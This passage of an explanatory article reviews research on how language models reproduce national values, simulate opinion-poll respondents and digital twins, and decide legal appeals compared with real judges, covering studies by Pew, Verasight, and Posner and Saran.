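| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language moved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137 on average but brought them no closer to people's answers. The distance was 0.337 before the change and 0.341 after. Asking for a prediction moved the answers by 0.261 and reduced the distance from 0.343 to 0.270, or by about a fifth. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer from the model with the full spread of human answers. On a yes-no question that splits people 62 to 38, any single answer is at least 0.38 away. Gemini's score excludes the 21% of prediction questions for which it gave no usable answer.

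Predictions improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and hardly at all for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. The models' default answers were already closer to those of Americans, which left less to correct, so the larger gains don't show that the models predict Jordanians' answers better than Americans'. For GPT-5.4, the gains were largest on questions about religion and science. It predicted broadly which countries were more religious, but it overestimated trust in institutions in India and underestimated it in China. Models seem to reproduce the differences between countries that people often write about, but to be less reliable on others.

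Wedgwood and colleagues tried three models built for particular regions, and all three did worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini. For Arabic-speaking countries, the Arabic model Jais's predictions moved slightly away from people's answers (−0.022), while GPT-5.4's moved 0.114 closer. The Russian and Hindi models did better than Jais. Jais and the Russian model have only 8 billion parameters each, which may explain some of the gap.

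Other tests also found that the language of the prompt changes models' answers but doesn't reliably bring them closer to local values. Aksoy (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, and they rated purity higher in Western languages than in Eastern ones, even though low purity ratings are part of the models' usual Western tilt. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compares the position that models treat as politically neutral in 16 languages. Some languages gave similar results, but these groups did not match civilisations. Naming the country in the prompt works better. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of GPT models in which this brought answers closer to local values for 71% to 81% of countries, though the models still defaulted to Western values to some extent.

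### Too little text, post-training or the questionnaires

The usual explanation for these errors is that models were trained on too little text from some countries. Dolan reports that Zewail and colleagues' models may have made more accurate estimates for countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. But those countries are also rich and Western, so we can't tell from this pattern which of these features matters. Jin and colleagues found that models matched people about as well in languages with little text as in major ones, which is some evidence against a simple shortage of text. However, their dilemmas were about car accidents, and a language may have plenty of text but little about how people view divorce or authority.

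More training text or a larger model may not be enough for a model to learn a country's values. *LKValues* (2026) tested models on 40 values that most Sri Lankans endorse, and newer, larger or more multilingual models did not reliably do better. Further training on examples based on those values substantially improved Qwen models in both English and Sinhala, but helped Aya-Expanse-8B less consistently. Some models can therefore learn local values from the right examples, though this doesn't show whether the values were missing from the original training text or suppressed by post-training.

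Post-training could give models a shared tilt if a few companies used similar rules and raters. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the companies' nationality matters. They gave the MFQ-2 and 19 ethical questions from the World Values Survey to ten Chinese and ten American models, then compared the answers with those of people in both countries. Every model's answers were closer to the Americans'. On the World Values Survey questions, this tilt was only about a tenth smaller for Chinese models. Prompting in Chinese and telling the model that it was Chinese also reduced the tilt only slightly.

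The tilt therefore can't come only from choices American companies make about their own models. Shared methods could still cause it. Chinese developers may have trained on the output of American models, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek, and companies in both countries train their models to be harmless. On the MFQ-2, the tilt came from statements about care, which Americans and the models rated highly and Chinese participants rated about average. Training a model to avoid harm could plausibly raise its care ratings, as Haslett and colleagues argue, and Zewail and colleagues also found that models overestimated care. But about half the text on the web is in English, which could have the same effect. All 20 models were finished assistants, so the results can't separate the two causes. Giving the same questionnaires to base models and to the assistants built from them would test this more directly.

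Part of the apparent error may come from the human data. Two countries' average ratings are comparable only if people in both understand the statements and use the scale in the same way. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of psychological tests, reports that the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire failed a check for such comparability in a study of 27 countries. The MFQ-2 did better in 19 countries, but Zewail and colleagues compared 48. If people in one country choose high numbers regardless of the statement, they will seem to have strong moral concerns, and a model that doesn't predict this habit will seem to underestimate those concerns.

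Two results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Zewail and colleagues found the same pattern using data from 63 countries and a different questionnaire, based on the theory that morality consists of ways of cooperating. A fault in the MFQ-2 is therefore less likely to be the cause, though a general habit of choosing high numbers could affect both questionnaires. Haslett and colleagues removed the effect of such habits by rescaling each person's and each model's ratings to the same average and spread, and the American tilt remained. The MFQ-2 did give a strange result for people, because the average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants, but the models' tilt was much larger.

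The evidence is firmer for some of the six concerns than for others. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared MFQ-2 averages with World Values Survey scores for the same concerns in 15 countries, using three language models to match survey questions to concerns. The two sources ranked countries similarly on purity, loyalty and authority, with correlations of at least 0.84, but agreed weakly or disagreed on the others. The finding that models underestimate purity is therefore better supported than the finding that they overestimate care, because a country that ranks high on care in one questionnaire may rank low in the other.

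## Opinion polls with simulated respondents

Errors like those in the estimates of national values also matter within one country, where a poll must be accurate for groups such as Democrats and Republicans, or people in their twenties and seventies. Some companies now ask language models what the public thinks instead of asking the public. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviews only real people. Its vice president of methods, Courtney Kennedy, gave ethical and scientific reasons for this in May 2026, and in September Pew published a test of simulated polling.

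A poll normally reports an overall result and separate results for groups. A model's default political views could distort both, so researchers have tried to find out which way models lean when they aren't told whom to answer as.

### Measuring a model's political slant

The quickest method is a forced-choice questionnaire such as the Political Compass Test. This online quiz presents 62 statements about the economy and society, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. It places respondents on a left-right scale and a libertarian-authoritarian scale. In the first years after ChatGPT's release, several studies gave models this quiz, and most placed them on the libertarian left. But the scores depend on how the quiz's makers weighted the statements, and they aren't compared with a human baseline.

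Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with real groups instead. They built OpinionQA, the collection of survey questions that SimBench later included, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew's polls. For each question, they took the probability that a model gave to each answer and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Their score for one question was

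similarity = 1 − (average number of steps answers must move) / (number of options − 1)

The measure penalises a small difference of opinion less than a large one. Suppose the options are "strongly approve", "somewhat approve", "somewhat disapprove" and "strongly disapprove". A model always answers "somewhat disapprove", while a group splits evenly between that and "strongly disapprove". Half the model's answers must move one step to match the group's, an average of 0.5, so the similarity is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. If the other half of the group had instead answered "strongly approve", those answers would be two steps away and the similarity would be 0.67.

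The nine models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The gap between the models' answers and the American public's was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated and well-off people. One of these post-trained models, text-davinci-003, assigned more than 99% probability to approving of President Biden's performance, on which the public was sharply divided. Telling the models to answer as members of a group didn't remove the gap.

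A third method rates what models write for users. In *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gave its models about 500 questions on 100 topics, some neutral and others slanted toward one side. Another model graded the replies for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side and echoing the user's slant. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Emotionally charged liberal questions drew more biased replies than charged conservative ones did.

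Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests, each asking for the same kind of help from opposing political sides. A grading model judged whether the two replies were equally thorough and engaged. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Each company designed the test on which its own models did well. Both tests measure how an assistant treats users, so a model can help both parties equally well and still estimate poorly how many Republicans support a law.

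### Forced choices and free answers

These methods can disagree about the same model. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed this and criticised most earlier work with the quiz. Many models declined to pick an answer unless the prompt forced them to, and their answers then depended on how the prompt forced them. Rewording a statement without changing its meaning could also change the answer. When the models could write freely, they sometimes took a different position from the one they had picked. A single point on the compass therefore shows how a model responds to one way of asking.

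Later work has partly answered the objection by measuring slant in realistic writing tasks. Röttger and colleagues built *IssueBench* (2025) from about 2.5 million writing requests on 212 political issues. Models leaned consistently toward one side on many issues, and the leanings were similar across models. On a subset of issues, they were closer to the views of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. Forced choice therefore does not fully explain the slant, but the size of the slant still depends on the task. Pradhan and colleagues found that Muse Glimmer took strong positions under a forced choice but rarely gave a verdict to a user who wanted advice.

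For simulated polls, the forced-choice results are arguably more relevant, since a poll is itself a forced-choice questionnaire. The objection about wording therefore applies fully, because changing a phrase may change the simulated public's answers. However, slant scores don't measure how a model answers when a persona prompt tells it to be someone else. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested this early on in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*. They gave ChatGPT the personas of participants in American election surveys and asked it to rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

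The average simulated ratings were close to the real ones, but individual ratings varied too little. Relationships between respondents' characteristics and their ratings often differed from those in the real survey, and the same prompt gave significantly different results three months later. A pollster who checked only the averages would have missed these problems.

### The Pew Research Center's test

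Pew's researchers built digital twins from profile information and compared their answers with the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that the simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

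Both patterns could arise because the model gives every simulated person the most common answer in their group. The invented figures below show the share of people who approve of the president, for a sample with 40% Democrats, 20% independents and 40% Republicans. The first simulation gives each person their party's most common answer, and the second moves each party's result halfway toward 50%.

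| | People | Most common answer | Halfway to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Independents | 40% | 0% | 45% |
| Republicans | 80% | 100% | 65% |
| Everyone | 44% | 40% | 47% |
| Gap between the two parties | 70 points | 100 points | 35 points |

In the first simulation, everyone in a party gives the same answer, and Democrats and Republicans take opposite sides. Its overall result is still only 4 points off, because the missing Democratic and independent approvers nearly cancel out the extra Republican ones. The second simulation halves the gap between the two parties and comes within 3 points overall. Checking only the overall result would miss the errors within parties, which average 20 points in the first simulation and 15 in the second when weighted by party size.

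Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, found something like the second pattern. Its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested a system called THESEUS, which missed the overall results by 6.6 points. It missed by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, and it pulled every group toward an even split. Verasight has a commercial interest in the failure of simulated polls, but from the arithmetic one would expect the groups' errors to partly cancel when the groups are combined.

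Pew found that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups, while Verasight found that they understated them. Both results can be right because the two tests used different systems and questions.

### Why group differences shrink on some topics and grow on others

The most-common-answer rule gives every member of a group that group's most common answer. This can widen or erase the gap between two groups, depending on whether their majorities agree. Suppose 45% of younger people and 60% of older people support a policy. The rule makes every younger person an opponent and every older person a supporter, so a gap of 15 points becomes 100. If the figures are instead 55% and 70%, the gap is still 15 points, but the rule produces 100% support in both groups and the gap disappears.

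Real models don't follow the rule this strictly, and they can also be wrong about which answer is most common. Their training text contains a great deal about how Democrats and Republicans differ on abortion, and probably much less about how Methodists and Baptists differ on parking charges. A model may overuse an association that is strong in the training text, and is likely to give groups similar answers when their labels have no association with the topic. This would also fit Vicario and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o mini understated national differences on divorce and exaggerated them on political violence.

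*Necessary for What?* (2026) found that eleven models preserved most group differences in people's circumstances, which follow fairly closely from income, age and education. The models flattened or reversed many differences in attitudes, which vary widely within every group. A comparison method trained on respondents' actual answers recovered most differences of both kinds, though fewer in attitudes. The information needed to tell the groups apart was therefore at least partly available, but the models did not use it.

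Reversals are worse than flattening for anyone who wants to know which group holds a view. In six of the eleven models, simulated respondents of Mexican origin were less likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American. Among real respondents, those of Mexican origin were more likely to consider it important. A plausible explanation is that the models' answers followed each group's apparent interests, while real people's answers did not.

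The study found the most lost and reversed differences between groups for religion in a Pew panel and for ethnic origin in an international survey. Data protection law treats both characteristics as sensitive. A researcher who adds them to persona prompts therefore exposes sensitive information about respondents to a model and gets some of its least reliable answers.

### Republicans and Black adults

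Larger errors for Republicans also appear outside Pew's test. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to simulate 340 participants in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. On a question about vaccines, all three models were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. The study covered just two questions, and only 38% of eligible participants took part in the web follow-up that supplied the data, so the agreement among three companies' models is more informative than the exact size of the errors.

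This could result from the liberal slant that earlier researchers measured, or from the model caricaturing Republicans. If a model's own answers resemble those of Democrats, a weak persona prompt will leave it close to Democrats and far from Republicans, so its simulated Republicans would be too liberal. If it caricatures Republicans, they would be too conservative. A larger average error doesn't distinguish these explanations because it ignores the direction of the error, and a model could easily be too liberal on vaccines and too conservative on immigration, or the reverse.

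In Verasight's figures, however, THESEUS was less accurate for Democrats than for Republicans. This would be expected from a system that pulls results toward 50%. In the invented approval question, Democrats are the more united party, so their results move further. Republicans will not always be the group with the largest error, so a researcher can't correct for slant by moving every simulated answer to the right.

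Verasight's first report has the best published numbers for Black respondents, and FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes its main results. The average error across the main demographic groups was about 8 points, but it reached 15 points for some, such as Black respondents on disapproval of Donald Trump. Smaller groups had even larger errors. Black Americans vote heavily Democratic, so a model that relied on that fact could make almost every Black persona disapprove of Trump. If 80% of a group disapproved and the model gave 95%, it would describe the majority correctly but reduce the share who did not disapprove from 20% to 5%, an error of 15 points.

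Kennedy made similar criticisms in the Pew Research Center's May interview, saying that AI-generated estimates stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well and understate disagreement. A simulation can understate disagreement while exaggerating the differences between groups, as in the approval example, where the parties are further apart than in reality and nobody disagrees with their own party.

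### Familiar questions and new ones

Verasight's first test shows how much the choice of question matters. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris compared a real survey from 2025 with simulated copies of its respondents. To simulate Trump's approval rating, the researchers turned each of 1,500 respondents into a persona and asked the model the survey's question once per persona. The options ran from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove", with "don't know/not sure" at the end, and the researchers randomly reversed the order of the scale as they would for people. GPT-4o mini did best of the five OpenAI models they tried.

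The average error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points across models. Even the best model overstated disapproval, and the models almost never answered "don't know", which about 3% of people chose. That omission makes little difference on a question about a president, since nearly everyone has an opinion. It would matter far more for an obscure bill, where a third of the public might have no view and a simulation that gave everyone one would be inventing their opinions.

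An error of about 4 points on presidential approval is respectable, but pollsters ask that question constantly and the results are widely available online. The models did much worse on less common questions. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that neither GPT-5 nor richer personas reliably solved the problem, and one result on immigration was off by 11.3 points. THESEUS likewise came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or lower-profile questions. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, compared 2,000 adults with a matched synthetic sample and found failures on non-political questions too, with accuracy depending on topic and question type.

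Simulated polls are most accurate on questions that published polls have already answered. This is a problem for the business case, because clients would pay mainly for answers they can't find in existing polls.

Larger samples don't help either. Raising the number of simulated respondents in THESEUS from 500 to 5,000 changed the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7. For a yes-no question, the expected squared error of a poll is

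error² = bias² + p(1 − p)/n

where p is the share that the simulation would give in an unlimited sample, n is the number of respondents and the bias is how far p lies from the truth. With a bias of 6.6 points and an even split, 500 respondents give a typical error of 7.0 points and 5,000 give 6.6. Only the second term shrinks with n. A simulated poll of 5,000 could still report a margin of error of about 1.4 points, calculated with the usual formula, and that would be badly misleading because the formula assumes the bias is zero.

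Elections provide a clearer test than opinion questions because the true answer becomes known on a set date. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated data with the results of 14 races. The simulated data had a root mean squared error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. These errors look larger than they are, because an error in the margin is about twice the error in either candidate's share, and 14 races is a small sample. Still, the simulation was less accurate than polling averages that were already available.

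Consumer research has produced better results. Suchecki and Florès describe a method that PyMC Labs developed with the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive. A model writes in its own words whether it would buy a product. Software then compares the text with a reference statement for each point on a rating scale and converts it into a distribution over those points. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked the products at about 90% of the reliability that people achieve when they answer twice, and the spread of answers was realistic. The developers ran this test themselves, and ranking toothpastes requires less precision than estimating what share of Black adults opposes a policy. The results are still evidence that asking a model directly for a number causes some of the problems with simulated respondents.

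### Is a simulated group better than the overall average?

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses a simulation's accuracy as the number of real people whose answers would give an equally good estimate, because errors in percentage points don't show whether the simulation adds anything to what a pollster already knows. The paper tested eleven GPT and Claude models, including some of the newest, on twenty groups such as women, younger voters and party members. It compared them with a method that used no model and predicted that every group's result would match the survey's overall result.

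| Prediction for a group | Worth in real respondents from that group | Typical error on an evenly split question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 20 points |
| Overall result for every group | 15 | 13 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27 | 10 points |
| *Men and women only* | | |
| Best model | 34 | 9 points |
| Overall result for both | 179 | 4 points |

The errors in the last column are approximate because they are converted using √(p(1 − p)/n) with p at 50%. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the eleven models, did worse than a method that assumes groups never differ. Claude Fable 5.2 did better, but its estimate was still only as accurate as a random sample smaller than a school class. For men and women, whose opinions on most questions are close to the national average, no model came near the accuracy of the method that assumes no differences. These are current models, so the problem is not limited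 to the older ones that Verasight first tested.

Suchecki and Florès also cite recent work in which six models did worse than random draws from the overall distribution of human answers. In the work they review, the most helpful persona details were party and ideology, which already predict many answers in American polls without a language model.

The comparison is partly unfair to the models, since the simple method starts from a real overall result that they did not have. When the researchers put that result in the prompt, all eleven models beat the simple method, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for every kind of group. Most of the improvement came from arithmetic that anyone could do outside the model:

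new estimate = real overall result + (simulated group result − simulated overall result)

If a model understates support by 10 points among the whole public and by 12 points among young people, the new estimate for young people is only 2 points too low. The method works when the two errors tend to rise and fall together. If they are equally large on average and have a correlation of r, the method multiplies the number of respondents the estimate is worth by 1/(2(1 − r)). The correlations in the study ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, so the formula predicts gains of about 1.6 to 4.5 times. The measured gains were 1.9 to 4.9 times.

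Those correlations indicate that the models made much the same mistake about every group on a given question. If each group had its own unrelated error, knowing the overall result would not improve the estimates for groups. A default that persists under every persona would produce this shared mistake, but so would misjudging national opinion, so the correlations can't show that the mistake is political or moral. A later section covers ways to correct simulated answers with a human sample.

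In Europe, too, a method that used no language model did better than the models: averaging survey results from neighbouring countries. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used the European Social Survey to simulate respondents from different countries. Some prompts addressed the model as the respondent, and others described the respondent in the third person. When the persona didn't include a country, the simulated national averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03 across questions. Adding the country raised it to 0.52. The neighbours' average was closer to each country's true level than any of the simulations, and it ranked the countries about as well. The models recovered almost nothing about individuals.

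### Political personas and moral foundations

In *Political Bias in LLMs*, Münker (2025) gave open models different political personas, had each combination of model and persona fill in a moral foundations questionnaire repeatedly, and compared the results with psychological studies of people with those politics. The simulated and human answers correlated only weakly, and the mismatch was largest for conservatives. Political labels might have been expected to work better than any others, because models have read so much about what liberals and conservatives believe.

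The answers also varied a lot between repetitions. This is different from variation between people, which earlier sections found to be too small in simulated answers. Real conservatives differ from one another, but each of them is fairly stable from week to week. If a single conservative persona rates loyalty 2 on one run and 5 on the next, that spread doesn't correspond to any difference between people. A simulated sample could therefore match the human standard deviation exactly and still be useless for finding out who holds which view.

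Münker attributes the failure to the models' alignment, meaning their post-training. This is plausible, especially for conservative personas, if raters preferred answers that stressed care over authority or purity. But weak correlations alone don't establish it. The models might have represented conservatives poorly before post-training, or the one-line persona may have had too little detail to predict answers to a questionnaire on which people with the same politics differ widely.

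The instruction that accompanies a persona can also push the model toward caricature. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) includes a wording from earlier research that tells the model others will read its choice and that it must convince them the choice came from the persona. A model following this instruction as a conservative may avoid supporting a higher minimum wage, because that answer would make the persona less recognisable. Real conservatives who support a higher minimum wage don't have to convince anyone that they are conservative.

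### Twins of particular people

Giving the model more information about a real person may reduce the stereotyping that a party label encourages. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) used two-hour interviews to build a simulated twin of each participant. The twins reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This comparison is fair because a twin can't be expected to match people's answers better than they do themselves. Another set of twins, built from answers to more than 500 questions, matched 72% of people's answers, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own.

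*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites these figures but reports much weaker results. In 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, the correlation between people's answers and their digital twins' answers averaged about 0.2. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model given no information about the person. They did worse on political questions than on social ones, and were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

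Twins can have high accuracy even when the correlation across people is low. If 90% of people give the same answer to a question, a twin that always gives that answer is right 90% of the time without identifying any dissenters. Correlation across people measures only how well twins predict who will answer differently, which is the reason for building them.

The study calls its twins funhouse mirrors because their distortions were systematic. The twins stereotyped people, differed too little from one another, represented some groups better than others, showed ideological biases and were too rational. This is consistent with evidence cited in *Necessary for What?* that twins given hundreds of a person's answers still responded much like twins given only demographic facts. *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), a report for *Science News*, describes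 a study that also concluded that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the individuals they are modelled on.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* tested six prompts and found that trying to make twins more accurate can also make the poll worse. Scoring prompts by the number of correct individual answers favours giving the most common answer every time, as does training that rewards raters' approval. A researcher who selects a prompt this way may therefore choose the one that removes the neutral and dissenting respondents. In that study, neutral answers were nearly absent with every prompt, and each model stayed biased in its own direction.

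## Simulated judges and jurors

A judge has to apply legal rules to a particular case and justify the result, whereas a survey respondent only has to give an opinion. Models already play some part in this work. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an American appeals judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. It also describes an arbitration association that has built an AI system for settling disputes. Some trial lawyers also rehearse their arguments before simulated juries.

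Legal formalism means deciding a case by rules and precedents (earlier court decisions on the same legal point), without regard to sympathy or policy. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to their sense of justice and to the likely consequences of a ruling. Several experiments have given the same case files to models and real judges, and in most of them the models were more formalist.

### A war crimes appeal

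In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal came from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding and abetting crimes against civilians because his army had supported the forces that committed them. The legal question was whether a conviction required that he had "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes. Each participant acted as an appeals judge and upheld or reversed the conviction.

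Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant and the precedent in the case file. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent held either that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, or that it was required, which supported reversal. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. A formalist should still give it some weight, but should disregard the defendant's character.

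GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times. Posner and Saran report the differences between the groups, and the percentages in this table follow from them.

| Convictions upheld | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent for conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent for conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent for reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
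| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent for reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Most of the disagreement is in the first row. When the precedent supported the sympathetic defendant's conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, 60 percentage points more often than the judges. In the other three rows it was within 16 points of them. The published figures imply that only ten judges saw the first combination, four of whom upheld the conviction. With so few, the judges' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain.

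GPT-4o also followed precedent less closely than the word "formalist" suggests. It upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported upholding them and 76% when the precedent called for reversal, while the students' rate fell from 92% to 60%. With the reversal precedent, GPT-4o was closer to the judges than to the students. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o is biased toward upholding, since appeals courts uphold most of the decisions they review. The judges upheld more convictions when the precedent called for reversal, an odd result that may be due to the small sample.

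All three groups also wrote a short explanation. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for judges and 63% for students. It never mentioned policy, which came up in 16% of the judges' explanations and 63% of the students'. Nobody mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have affected the judges' decisions.

That silence supports Posner and Saran's main explanation for the model's behaviour. A model learns about judging largely from published opinions and textbooks, which contain the reasons judges give but may omit what moved them. If so, training a model on more opinions would not teach it to decide as judges do. Posner and Saran also consider post-training as a possible cause, since developers may have trained models to respect the rule of law.

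### Telling the model to decide like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried several prompts to bring GPT-4o's decisions closer to the judges'. They measured success partly by the average gap between the model's and the judges' rates of upholding convictions across the four combinations. With the original prompt, this gap was 21 percentage points.

One prompt asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 for three of the combinations and 17 for the fourth, or 71% overall, close to the 74% of real judges who upheld it. But the real rates ranged from 40% to 100% across the combinations, so the average gap between predicted and real rates rose to 23 points. Asking for a prediction improved simulated survey answers in earlier sections, but here it approximated the judges' overall rate without showing what influenced their decisions.

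Another prompt told the model to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, because real judges often do. The average gap fell to 18 points, the smallest of any prompt, but GPT-4o still treated the two defendants about the same. The gap shrank because the model stopped responding to precedent, which the judges hadn't followed either. In its explanations, GPT-4o mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but treated it as irrelevant to guilt. Rewording the instruction, including a version about remorse, made no significant difference. A researcher who looked only at the average gap would have chosen this prompt and wrongly concluded that it made the model respond to how sympathetic a defendant was.

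Posner and Saran next used a classic teaching text, Lon Fuller's "The Case of the Speluncean Explorers" (1949). In it, trapped cave explorers kill and eat one of their party, and five fictional judges with different legal philosophies disagree about whether the survivors are guilty of murder. GPT-4o read the text and predicted how each judge would decide Horvat's appeal in the version where the precedent supported conviction. It predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. But when Posner and Saran told it to decide the appeal itself using each of the five philosophies, it upheld the conviction every time. When told to use legal realism, it cited moral and practical considerations as further reasons for applying the precedent.

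GPT-4o could describe a judge who reverses, but instructing it to reason like that judge didn't change its ruling. This resembles the earlier finding about witnesses to a crime, where models predicted that people would protect a friend but answered that they themselves would report one.

The most confusing result came from a prompt asking GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. The model responded more strongly to precedent than before, and it also responded to whether the defendant was sympathetic. Posner and Saran write that this brought it closer to the judges in a critical way. But by their description, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, while the judges did so less often. When Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern in a later test, they called it a reversed effect.

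The description of the scholar result could be mistaken, but GPT-4o's original answers differed in the same direction, upholding 90% of the sympathetic defendant's convictions and 84% of the unsympathetic one's. If the description is right, the scholar prompt gave the model a bias opposite to the judges'. Posner and Saran also call the effect slightly stronger than the judges' because its p-value was lower (0.012 against 0.025). That doesn't follow, because a p-value also depends on sample size, and the experiment had only 31 judges. The abstract of the 2025 working paper version of *Judge AI* reports "no success" in making the model act more like human judges, which is the safer conclusion. When a final prompt described the model as a subject in a social science experiment, it still responded to precedent and ignored sympathy.

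### Other models and the full documents

Posner and Saran repeated the original experiment 14 times, using seven models at different temperatures. In 12 of these runs, the model was closer to the students than to the judges. The two exceptions were the GPT-4.1 runs.

| Model and temperature | Documents | Average gap from judges | Average gap from students | Response to sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
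| GPT-4o, 0.7 (original) | Summaries | 21 points | 11 points | No |
| o4-mini, 1.0 | Summaries | 31 | 9 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 1.0 | Full | 58 | 33 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.7 | Full | 50 | 23 | Opposite to judges |
| Llama 4 Scout, 1.0 | Full | 34 | 24 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1, 0.7 | Full | 25 | 35 | No |
| GPT-4.1, 1.0 | Full | 7 | 29 | Yes |

Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students than to the judges, but far from both. It was almost exactly where someone who followed the precedent every time would be, about 58 points from the judges and 35 from the students. The Gemini models were therefore stricter about precedent than the students and much less like the judges than GPT-4o had been.

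GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 1.0 came within 7 points of the judges, the best match in the study. At 0.7, the same model's decisions tended to go against the precedent and were unaffected by the defendant's character. A researcher who tested only the higher temperature might have concluded that the model could simulate federal judges.

Some models responded to sympathy once they received the full documents. Of the eight runs with full documents, three leaned in the judges' direction, one leaned in the opposite direction and four showed no effect. None of the runs with summaries showed an effect. GPT-4o had summarised the trial judgment and the precedent because they were too long for it, and Posner and Saran think the summaries probably removed the subtle details about the defendant.

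This explanation is doubtful, because the same paper reports that those details appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. The summaries may have changed the balance in some other way, for example by shortening the account of the crimes. The models that received full documents were also mostly different from those that received summaries, so the comparison can't show whether the model or the text it received made the difference. Testing one model on both versions would settle this.

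The experiment has other limits. It used a single, unusual case. The judges had about an hour, which may explain why three of them wrote reasons that contradicted their own rulings. A judge could also argue that remorse is relevant to what the defendant intended, in which case responding to it would not depart from the law. Running one model 100 times is also not equivalent to asking 100 judges. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with the same settings and random seeds, 24 of the 100 decisions changed, although the overall pattern did not.

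### A car accident and a cap on damages

The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case, repeating an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. A woman was severely injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judge had to decide which state's law applied.

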